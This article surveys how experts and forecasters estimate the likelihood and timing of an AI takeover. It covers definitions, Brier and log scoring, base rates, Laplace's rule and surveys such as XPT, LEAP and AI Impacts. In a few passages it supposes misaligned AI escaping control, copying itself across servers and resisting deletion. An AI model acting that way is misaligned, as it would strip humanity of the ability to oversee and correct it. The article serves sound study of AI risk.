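# Can anyone predict when and how an AI takeover would happen? Forecasts, expert judgement and scenario planning

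## What a takeover forecast claims and how forecasts are scored

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. Novelists and film-makers have long used the idea. More recently, AI researchers, professional forecasters and governments have considered whether it could really happen, and some have given it a probability or a date.

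The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes two groups of eleven people, one worried about AI and one sceptical of the danger, who debated the risk for eight weeks in 2023. By the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. To judge either figure, readers need to know what event it refers to, by what date, and how the forecast would be scored.

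### Takeover and the events that stand in for it

Survey designers rarely ask about takeover itself because it is hard to define. They ask instead about events that are easier to define, and a careless reader can mistake the answers for estimates of takeover.

One such event is human extinction, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines as no living member of *Homo sapiens* remaining. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT), a months-long contest in which the Forecasting Research Institute had experts and practised forecasters try to persuade one another, counted a world population under 5,000 as extinction, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the contest. A "catastrophe" requires far fewer deaths. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines one as an event that kills, within five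 years, more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects the simpler definition, on which only extinction counts, partly because the species will inevitably die out. The wider definition includes permanent disempowerment, which Sienicki and Sienicki describe as the loss of all meaningful influence over civilisation's course and of any realistic way to regain it. People could be numerous and prosperous and still be disempowered in this sense. Governments tend to speak of "loss of control" instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A program that copies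 itself across the world's servers and resists deletion might meet this definition even if it has no power over people.

Suppose that by 2050 AI systems run most power grids, ports, banks and armies. That world could develop in several ways, and some of these events could happen without the others.

| What happens next | Takeover? | Over 10% dead within five years? | Extinction? | Survivors permanently disempowered? |
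| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The systems seize command, keep everybody fed and rich, and never give it back | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A terrorist group uses AI to design a virus that kills 15% of people in two years; governments recover | No | Yes | No | No |
| The same virus kills everyone | No | Yes | Yes | No survivors |
| Parliaments willingly hand over one decision after another until nobody can reverse it | No | No | No | Yes |
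| The systems seize command, and a fifth of humanity dies over thirty years of steady fighting | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The fourth row is awkward because the takeover would have no clear date. The handover would become a takeover if people later wanted their powers back and could not get them, but this would not happen on any single day.

A published probability applies only to the event its question defines. For the 20% and the 0.12%, the Forecasting Research Institute counted only extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, with annual world output below $1 trillion or a population under one million for at least a million years. A takeover that left people alive and rich would not have counted. The participants answered a separate question about takeover, and the institute concedes that its definition of takeover may not match people's intuitions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in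 *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers for the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a single answer covers outcomes that are in separate rows of the table.

Sienicki and Sienicki put the same point as an equation. Let E be any existential outcome and C a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about. Then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C).

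If someone gives the catastrophe a 10% chance and thinks one such catastrophe in five would be permanent, the first term is 2%. If they also give a 3% chance to a gradual and bloodless loss of power, the total is 5%. Questions about mass death don't cover that 3%.

Forecasters use the "clairvoyance test" to check a question for loose wording. As Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues explain in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the words mean. "Will AI take over by 2100?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask how long control must last, and whose wishes matter if some people welcome the takeover.

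### Whether, when and how

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control as unusually ambiguous. A person can have a firm view on one of these without having a view on the others.

A forecast of whether an AI takeover will happen needs a probability and a deadline. The deadline matters because part of the disagreement over whether it will happen is about when. The two groups of 2023 gave similar medians, 40% and 30%, for the probability of a wide range of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

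Forecasters express dates as a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the year in which AI reaches a stated level of ability. In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three years, each paired with a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, and the average reached 50% in 2047. The form of the question had a large effect. Respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities put the 50% point 34 years away, while those who were given probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away.

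A timeline for AI capability doesn't give a date for takeover, since capable AI might stay under control. Some questions ask for a date on the condition that a catastrophe happens. *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019), on the prediction site Metaculus, asks when it will happen. A forecaster could answer "2040" and still think a catastrophe very unlikely. If they see a 2% chance of a catastrophe this century, and a 50% chance that it happens by 2040 if it happens this century, their forecast for a catastrophe by 2040 is 1%.

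That is a conditional forecast, a probability for one event given another. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses them heavily. In mid-2026 its organisers described a slow world, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and a rapid one, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The median expert gave an AI catastrophe (the 10% definition) a 2% chance by 2100 in the slow world and 10% in the rapid one. To combine these into one overall probability, a forecaster has to weight each world by how likely it is. If these were the only two possibilities and the rapid one had a 40% chance, the total would be 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%. Two people who agree on both conditional probabilities can still disagree about the total if they weight the worlds differently.

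The slow and rapid worlds are scenarios. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, and its writer need not think it likely. It becomes a forecast when somebody attaches a probability to it. Accounts of how a takeover would unfold are usually scenarios, and adding detail to them makes them less probable, even though it can make them feel more believable. If a story needs ten steps, and each has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance. The low probability of one story does not make takeover itself improbable, because many different stories may end in takeover.

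### Calibration, resolution and two scores

A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that 10% forecasts come true 10% of the time. That is a modest achievement taken alone. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who announces "30%" every morning has perfect calibration and gives nobody a reason to carry an umbrella. A rival says 80% on a third of the mornings and 5% on the rest, and it rains on 80% and 5% of those days. The rival is equally well calibrated and also has resolution, the skill of telling events that happen from events that do not. (Confusingly, forecasters also say that a question "resolves" when its outcome becomes known.)

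The Brier score combines both qualities. With p for the forecast, and o equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the score on one question is

Brier score = (p − o)².

Forecasters average it over many questions, and lower is better. The first weather forecaster averages 0.21 and the rival 0.085. The logarithmic score, or log score, uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

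log score = −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not.

Lower scores are again better in this form. Under either rule, forecasters score best on average by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 30% expects a Brier score of 0.21 if they say 30%, and 0.25 if they say 10% or 50%.

How the two rules score small probabilities matters a good deal for AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay critical of such estimates, reports that the median XPT forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. In 2100, these forecasts would score as follows.

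| | Forecast of 0.38% | Forecast of 3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log score, no extinction | 0.004 | 0.030 |
| Log score, extinction | 5.57 | 3.51 |
| Brier score, no extinction | 0.00001 | 0.0009 |
| Brier score, extinction | 0.992 | 0.941 |

On the log score, the lower forecast beats the higher one by about 0.027 if humanity survives, but loses by about 2.07, some 78 times as much, if it does not. Anyone who thinks the true chance is above roughly 1.3% should therefore expect the 3% forecast to score better. The Brier score penalises confident mistakes less heavily, with a maximum penalty of 1. Under the log score, a forecast of exactly 0% for an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. Survival to 2100 would be a single outcome that both groups expected, so it would be very weak evidence of which group judged better.

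### Track records and base rates

Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on questions that resolve within months or a few years. The name comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who in the 1980s began collecting checkable predictions from political experts and waiting for the results. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes an accuracy index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and a person who always says 50% scores 50. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the same as someone who gives 68.9% to every event on a list that all happen and 31.1% to every event on a list that all fail to happen. That person's Brier score would be about 0.097. AI surveys usually compare superforecasters with domain experts, meaning people who work on AI or its risks.

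Forecasters of either kind often start with a reference class, the past cases they compare with the new one, and its base rate, how often the event happened in those cases. A car insurer, for example, looks at accidents among similar drivers. In politics it is less clear which class to use. No country had left the eurozone before 2015, but Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and each class has its own base rate.

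The number of past catastrophes also depends on the definition. *The Extinction Tournament* notes that Genghis Khan's conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's people, but over decades. Recorded history may contain no catastrophe if the definition requires 10% of people to die within five years, but it contains at least two if the window is fifty years.

### Adding up risk over the years

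A base rate often comes as a risk per year, while the question concerns a century. If the chance is f in every year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

The term in brackets is the chance of getting through one year, and raising it to the power T gives the chance of getting through all T years. With a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, an example from Tetlock and colleagues, the risk over 100 years is 63.4%. Some people add the yearly figures and get 100%, while others average them and get 1%. Adding is nearly right over short periods (it gives 5% for five years, when the correct figure is 4.9%), but the error grows with time. If the yearly risk is constant, a forecaster who gives 20% for the first five years should give 36% for ten and 67% for twenty-five. Tetlock and colleagues warn against answers that barely rise as the period lengthens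 and answers that jump to certainty.

The formula can also convert a total probability over a period into a yearly one. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the experts' 3% is about 0.04% a year, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.005%.

However, a constant yearly risk describes takeover poorly. The risk was nil when computers were weak, and most people who worry about it expect it to be concentrated around the arrival of very capable AI. The risks in different years are also probably not independent. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the yearly risk is 2% and that there is no risk at all. The average is 1% a year, but the chance of a takeover within a century is 43%, compared with 63.4% if each year carried an independent 1% risk, because the same unknown fact determines the risk in every year. Much of the argument over AI is likewise about whether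 the danger is real in the first place.

### Why takeover is a hard case

No AI takeover has happened, so there is no obvious class of past cases to count. Calibration can only be measured across many similar forecasts, and there would be at most one takeover outcome to score.

Extinction would also leave nobody to score the forecasts. A forecaster who gave it a 0.38% chance would never receive the penalty of 5.57, and one who gave it 3% would never benefit from the better score. The XPT's organisers dealt with the long wait for results by rewarding participants for predicting one another's forecasts, which measures agreement and is only a proxy for accuracy. If people survived a takeover, they might be able to check the forecasts, though with little power to act on the results.

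A forecast can also change the outcome. Harford observes that predictions are often attempts to shape the future. A government that believes a 20% estimate may restrict the most dangerous systems, and if no takeover follows, the estimate may still have been right about a world without the restrictions. Some LEAP respondents allow for such reactions in their answers, expecting early disasters to bring protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Others may leave them out, and unless forecasters say whether they included them, two people with the same beliefs can publish different numbers. A forecast can also raise the risk, since a company that reads that its rivals will soon have very powerful AI has a reason to hurry.

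## What experts and forecasters say about likelihood and date

Most published numerical forecasts come from organised surveys, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has the fullest recent set. LEAP surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, and asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions for comparison. According to its founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project aims to quantify what these groups expect of AI and find out why.

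### Likelihood

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely it is that an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a probability of 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% by the same dates if it is rapid.

Rapid progress thus multiplies the risk about twelvefold by 2030 and fivefold by the later dates. But even with rapid progress, the risk accumulates slowly, at roughly 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year after that, with no peak around the arrival of very capable AI.

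The overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 depends on how likely each scenario is. *Introducing LEAP* reports that when the panel began in 2025, the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in that middle scenario is between 2% and 10%, the total is about 4% to 8%. This calculation is rough because it mixes averages with medians and combines answers from different years. A reader's comment under the announcement also disputes that the institute reported the 23% and 28% correctly.

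The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. In the rapid world, the median expert put it at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow world, the share attributed to AI was about 30%. Some forecasters who gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming so closely tied to other dangers, such as war and disease, that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine.

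The panel considers smaller disasters far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

People who work on existential risk give much higher probabilities. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of that field, surveyed the people due to attend. Of those, 59 agreed to make their answers public. The median chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

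These 59 experts are not a neutral sample. People who think the danger is small rarely build a career on reducing it, and the organisers warn that the group probably leans towards concern. One critic complained that the guest list favoured a circle of like-minded people, and an organiser replied that the guests' views had varied widely. The question also did not mention AI, so a nuclear war that wiped out humanity would count.

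The most widely quoted survey of ordinary AI researchers dates from October 2023, when AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues and received 2,778 replies. AI Impacts gave 1,321 of the respondents the general version of its extinction question, which asked about "future AI advances" and set no deadline. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that their median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the survey's first write-up, reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

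In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other dangers made and debated forecasts in four stages over four months. The organisers rewarded accuracy and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. At the end, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among the superforecasters and 3% among the AI experts. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by the end of 2030 was one in a million.

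The individual estimates behind those medians varied widely. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates for 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill everyone. When the organisers asked them to suppose that very powerful AI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI.

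### Questions about takeover itself

The LEAP and XPT figures are forecasts of deaths, and those from AI Impacts and the summit's organisers combine extinction with disempowerment, so none of the figures so far is a probability of takeover.

In 2022, thirteen members of Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, estimated the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Their combined estimate was 25% by 2100, assuming no catastrophe came before AI was capable of a takeover. That is about 65 times the XPT superforecasters' median for extinction. Much of the gap may come from the difference in questions, since a takeover need not kill everyone, but thirteen people is also a very small sample.

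Among the large surveys, AI Impacts's came closest to asking about a takeover. In one version of its 2023 question, AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and Grace and colleagues report a median of 10%. That is twice the median for the general question, even though the narrower event can't be more likely, since every disaster that results from a failure of control is also a disaster caused by AI. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but AI Impacts had found the same pattern in 2022. Perhaps the narrower wording brought to mind a particular danger that the general question did not.

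Converting extinction forecasts into takeover forecasts requires an estimate of how deadly a takeover would be. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has guessed that, if AI took over, about half of the people then alive would die and the chance of complete extinction would be about 25%. If he is right, and if AI could cause extinction only by taking over, the XPT medians would imply a chance of takeover of about 1.5% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. Greenblatt's 25% covers the 300 years after the takeover, so the implied chances would be higher if some of those extinctions came after 2100.

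### Dates

Forecasters have often given dates for very capable AI but rarely for a takeover. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports what the LEAP panel said about artificial general intelligence (AGI) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agree that it has.

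The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 applies only if AGI comes at all, a condition that is easy to overlook. With an 80% chance of AGI this century, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057 if the experts' probabilities rise evenly between 2050 and 2065.

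The 59 safety leaders expect AGI more than twenty years earlier than the LEAP experts do. Their median date for a 50% chance was 2033, and none gave a date after 2045. A difference in definitions does not explain the gap, because the safety leaders' definition required AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including many physical ones, and several said that this pushed their dates later. Those who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

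Experts' forecasts have moved both earlier and later over the years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll, first published in short form in 2014, in which the median respondent gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by around 2040–2050. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2060. A year later that date was 2047, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey*. The median LEAP expert of 2026, after years of very fast progress, gives a date close to the one in the 2014 poll. The questions differ, though, and a forecaster can expect AI to improve quickly and still think the last few tasks will take decades.

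Experts and superforecasters have recently come to expect larger effects from AI. LEAP uses a ten-level scale of technological importance devised by the American forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. A group of 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Experts now give level 10 an 11% chance on average. A takeover would surely belong at that level, so their average estimate of the chance of one by 2040 should be no more than 11%.

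Superforecasters are no longer clearly the more cautious group. In 2026 they expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did and gave a higher probability of a harmful event by 2050.

| Survey | Who answered | Event | Median chance and spread | Date for even odds of very capable AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEAP, April–June 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
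| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 leaders in existential risk and AI safety | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25%; middle half 14–50% | 2033 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 1,321 published AI researchers (2,778 in the whole survey) | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5%; middle 90% 0–70% | 2047 |
| XPT, 2022 | 80 superforecasters, 89 experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3%; middle 90% of all, one in a million to 37% | 2060 (superforecasters) |
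| Samotsvety, 2022 | 13 forecasters | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, if no catastrophe comes first | 25% | – |

### Statements by individuals

Several prominent researchers spoke publicly about the risk in autumn 2026, after Jacob Coxon of Anthropic accused AI companies of risking human extinction. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

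Forbes Australia reported that Christiano spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. He named takeover itself and gave a deadline, which most surveys don't do. But one listener may take "high" to mean 10% and another 60%, and without a number nobody will be able to compute a Brier score for the forecast in 2029. On any reading, his estimate is far above the 1% chance that the median LEAP expert gives an AI catastrophe by 2030 even if progress is rapid, though a takeover that killed few people would not count on that question.

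Other specialists reject such warnings. In *Will AI kill us all*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) calls it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone. He argues that existing systems improve particular components under human direction, and that nobody has shown a machine that can keep improving its general intelligence by itself.

Lists of well-known people's estimates circulate widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes one ranging from below 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, who writes on AI safety. It warns that "doom" means different things in different entries. For example, it lists Christiano at 46%, his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future, in any way, within ten years of building powerful AI. His estimate for an AI takeover was 22%.

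### How wording changes the answer

Small changes to a question can move the date by decades. The 2047 date from AI Impacts' 2023 survey is for machines that can do every *task*. The survey asked other researchers when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116, according to Grace and colleagues. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so anyone who believed the first date would have little reason to believe the second.

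The XPT superforecasters were no more consistent, and any of three forecasts could be quoted as their AI timeline. They gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060. In a survey at the end of the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour or would transform the economy as much as if it could. They gave a 3.75% chance that world output would rise more than 15% above its previous peak in at least one year by 2070.

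The format of the answer may matter even more. The XPT's organisers asked some members of the public to give the chance of extinction as a percentage. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were nearly a million times lower.

AI Impacts, in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, doubts that its respondents make this mistake. It argues that researchers who meant a tiny probability but felt obliged to write a whole number would have written 0% or 1%, not the median answer of 5%. It adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher answers. Both arguments are reasonable, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on AI researchers, so it is unclear how many of those who answered 5% would give a different answer in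 another format.

Some surveys ask experts which AI risks worry them most, without asking for probabilities. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" For most of them, it was not existential danger. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can think extinction 5% likely and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts were asked to pick the three of 24 risks that concerned them most for 2025–2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at only 26.8%.

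Other surveys ask what people want done or how much risk they would accept. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most of the American national security specialists surveyed judged that the risk of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level they would accept for global leadership in AI. These answers show that respondents are worried, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is, since one person might want to stop at a 1% risk and another might continue at 20%.

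### Who answers

Different groups can give very different answers to nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, they answered a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' extinction question. Their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers. Self-selection is probably not the whole explanation, because the organisers had added a phrase about AI development going "unimpeded" and AI had advanced for over two years between the two surveys.

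AI researchers who answer surveys have selected themselves too. Only 15% of those AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objects that researchers who are not worried about AI may have ignored the email. In principle, this could change the result completely. About half of the respondents, or 7% to 8% of everyone invited, gave an estimate of 5% or more. The median for everyone invited would be 5% only if about half of those who did not reply would also have given at least 5%.

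AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that people who did not respond would have answered much as the respondents did. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only about 10% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. The median estimate among those who had given the subject little or very little thought was also 5%.

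The last of these is the strongest evidence that activists did not drive the result. It also weakens the case for treating the answers as expert judgement, because people who can barely remember considering a question are not obviously better than anyone else at answering it. AI Impacts concedes that the forecasts are inconsistent and should count as rough estimates, but it correctly points out that they disprove the belief that nobody who works on AI is worried.

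About half of the XPT's experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of its superforecasters, so the experts who stayed through months of debate about existential risk may not be typical of their profession.

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. The more expensive models, which are usually the more capable, tended to give higher figures. But 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, in which case treating them as 241 new forecasts would count the same people's opinions twice.

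### Median and mean

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the press reports both as what "AI researchers think". If ten researchers answered 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 69%, their median would be 5% and their mean 16.2%, as in the survey. The two highest answers account for nearly three-quarters of that mean, and without them it would fall to 5.4%.

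Neither number is more correct than the other. The median is a good guide to what a typical researcher believes, and it would not change if the person at 69% moved to 99%. The mean gives weight to a worried minority, which makes sense if they may have noticed something others missed, but a few careless answers can distort it. On extinction, most answers are close to zero and a few are very high, so using the mean instead of the median can triple the headline figure.

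AI Impacts' combined dates also depend on the curves fitted to each person's answers. If a researcher's last answer is a 50% chance in forty years, the rest of that person's forecast comes from the curve. The choice of curve and the way of merging hundreds of them are both matters of judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

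## The case for low probabilities, from base rates

Most superforecasters put the chance that AI wipes out humanity this century well below 1%. They reach that estimate much as they would for any other question, by starting from how often events of this kind have happened and moving away from that frequency only as far as the evidence requires. They also expect governments and companies to react to warning signs. Their reasons are on record in the arguments each XPT team wrote up and in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), which describes at length a 2023 debate between worried and sceptical forecasters. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters.

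### Starting from the record

The method works well for pandemics. *The Extinction Tournament* gives a base rate of about 25% per century, or 20% from 2022 to 2100, based on centuries of data on natural plagues. Forecasters then lower this figure because medicine has improved. They may lower it by different amounts, but they all start from the same base rate and must give a reason to move far from it.

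Forecasters can also use base rates for disasters in general. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's people within a decade, which implies about a 2% chance of such an event each year. Its rate for events that kill a tenth of humanity is about 0.2% a year, or 14% over 75 years. That figure covers every cause, so the risk from AI alone would be only part of it, unless AI adds a danger that did not exist in the past.

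No AI takeover has happened, but a forecast of exactly zero would be reckless. Forecasters need a way to estimate a small positive probability from a record with no cases.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace supplied one. Suppose that every trial carries the same unknown chance of the event, and that before seeing any trials a forecaster considers every value of that chance, from 0 to 1, equally likely. If the event has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it happens on the next trial is

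(s + 1) / (n + 2).

In effect, the rule adds two imaginary trials to the record, one where the event happened and one where it did not. With no record, it gives a probability of 1/2. If the event has never happened, the estimate shrinks as the record grows but never reaches zero.

Modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or roughly 2,667 periods of 75 years, and have not gone extinct in any of them. Laplace's rule of succession therefore gives a 1/2,669 chance of extinction, or about 0.04%, in the next 75 years. Applying the rule to single years instead gives the same answer for the next 75 years.

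Now suppose the forecaster counts technologies instead. Say there have been 20 transformative ones, such as farming, gunpowder, steam power and electricity, and none has caused such a catastrophe. The same rule gives a 1/22 chance, or about 4.5%, that the next one will. That is about 120 times the first answer, even though neither record includes a catastrophe. For comparison, the estimates of the sceptics and the worried group in 2023 differed by a factor of about 170.

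The method works well for the first result, because 200,000 years of survival make a high natural risk of extinction very hard to believe. The second result depends heavily on the two imaginary trials, because 20 real ones are too few to outweigh them. There is also no agreed list of transformative technologies, and somebody who counted 100 would get 1%.

A third reference class is the 70 years since AI research began in 1956, during which no AI has taken over. From this record, Laplace's rule gives a 51% chance of a takeover in the next 75 years. This figure isn't credible, because the rule assumes a constant risk and early computers posed none. The 0.04% figure has the same flaw, since almost all of those 200,000 years passed before anyone had built a computer.

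One response is to use many reference classes. Freitas-Groff (2023) collected dozens for the effects of superhuman AI, gave less weight to those that seemed less relevant, and averaged the results. The result also depends on which type of average is used. If one class gives 10% and another 0.001%, their arithmetic mean is about 5% and their geometric mean is 0.1%. Critics argue that AI has no reference class at all. The sceptics of 2023 granted that no class was perfect, but thought it safer to start from a long record than from a theory about machines that did not yet exist.

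### Why they adjust so little

Forecasters who give low estimates still generally expect very capable AI to arrive this century. In 2023 the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, slightly more than the worried group's 88%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in 2026 superforecasters gave an 80% chance of AGI this century.

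The sceptics doubt that such ability would quickly become power. Self-driving cars handled most driving long before they could handle all of it, and the sceptics expect a similar "long tail" of important tasks that still need people. They think robots will lag behind software, because abstract reasoning has proved easier to automate than many physical skills that humans barely notice using. New inventions also take years to test, pay for and install. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would be built this century but not widely used, compared with 4% in the worried group. Experts on the LEAP panel have given similar reasons. One wrote that "radical change in major systems just takes longer than 4-5 years", in a comment quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

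When XPT superforecasters were told to assume AGI by 2070, they raised their estimates of extinction risk, but only to 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. These figures come from Rose Hadshar, who summarised the tournament's AI results with its organisers. If the superforecasters kept that 1% estimate and gave AGI an 80% chance, their overall estimate would be about 0.8%. This rough calculation combines two different surveys, but it suggests that a superforecaster can think AGI is likely this century and still put the risk of extinction by 2100 below 1%.

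The sceptics also see extinction as requiring a long series of steps. Somebody has to build a superintelligence, and it has to acquire dangerous goals, escape control, obtain the physical means to kill everyone, and do so before anyone stops it. If each of these five steps has a 25% chance given the ones before, the total is about 0.1%, close to the sceptics' median. A worried participant replied that if survival needs several things to go right, multiplying their probabilities makes survival look unlikely too. Both calculations are valid, and the two sides disagree about which outcome to treat as the default.

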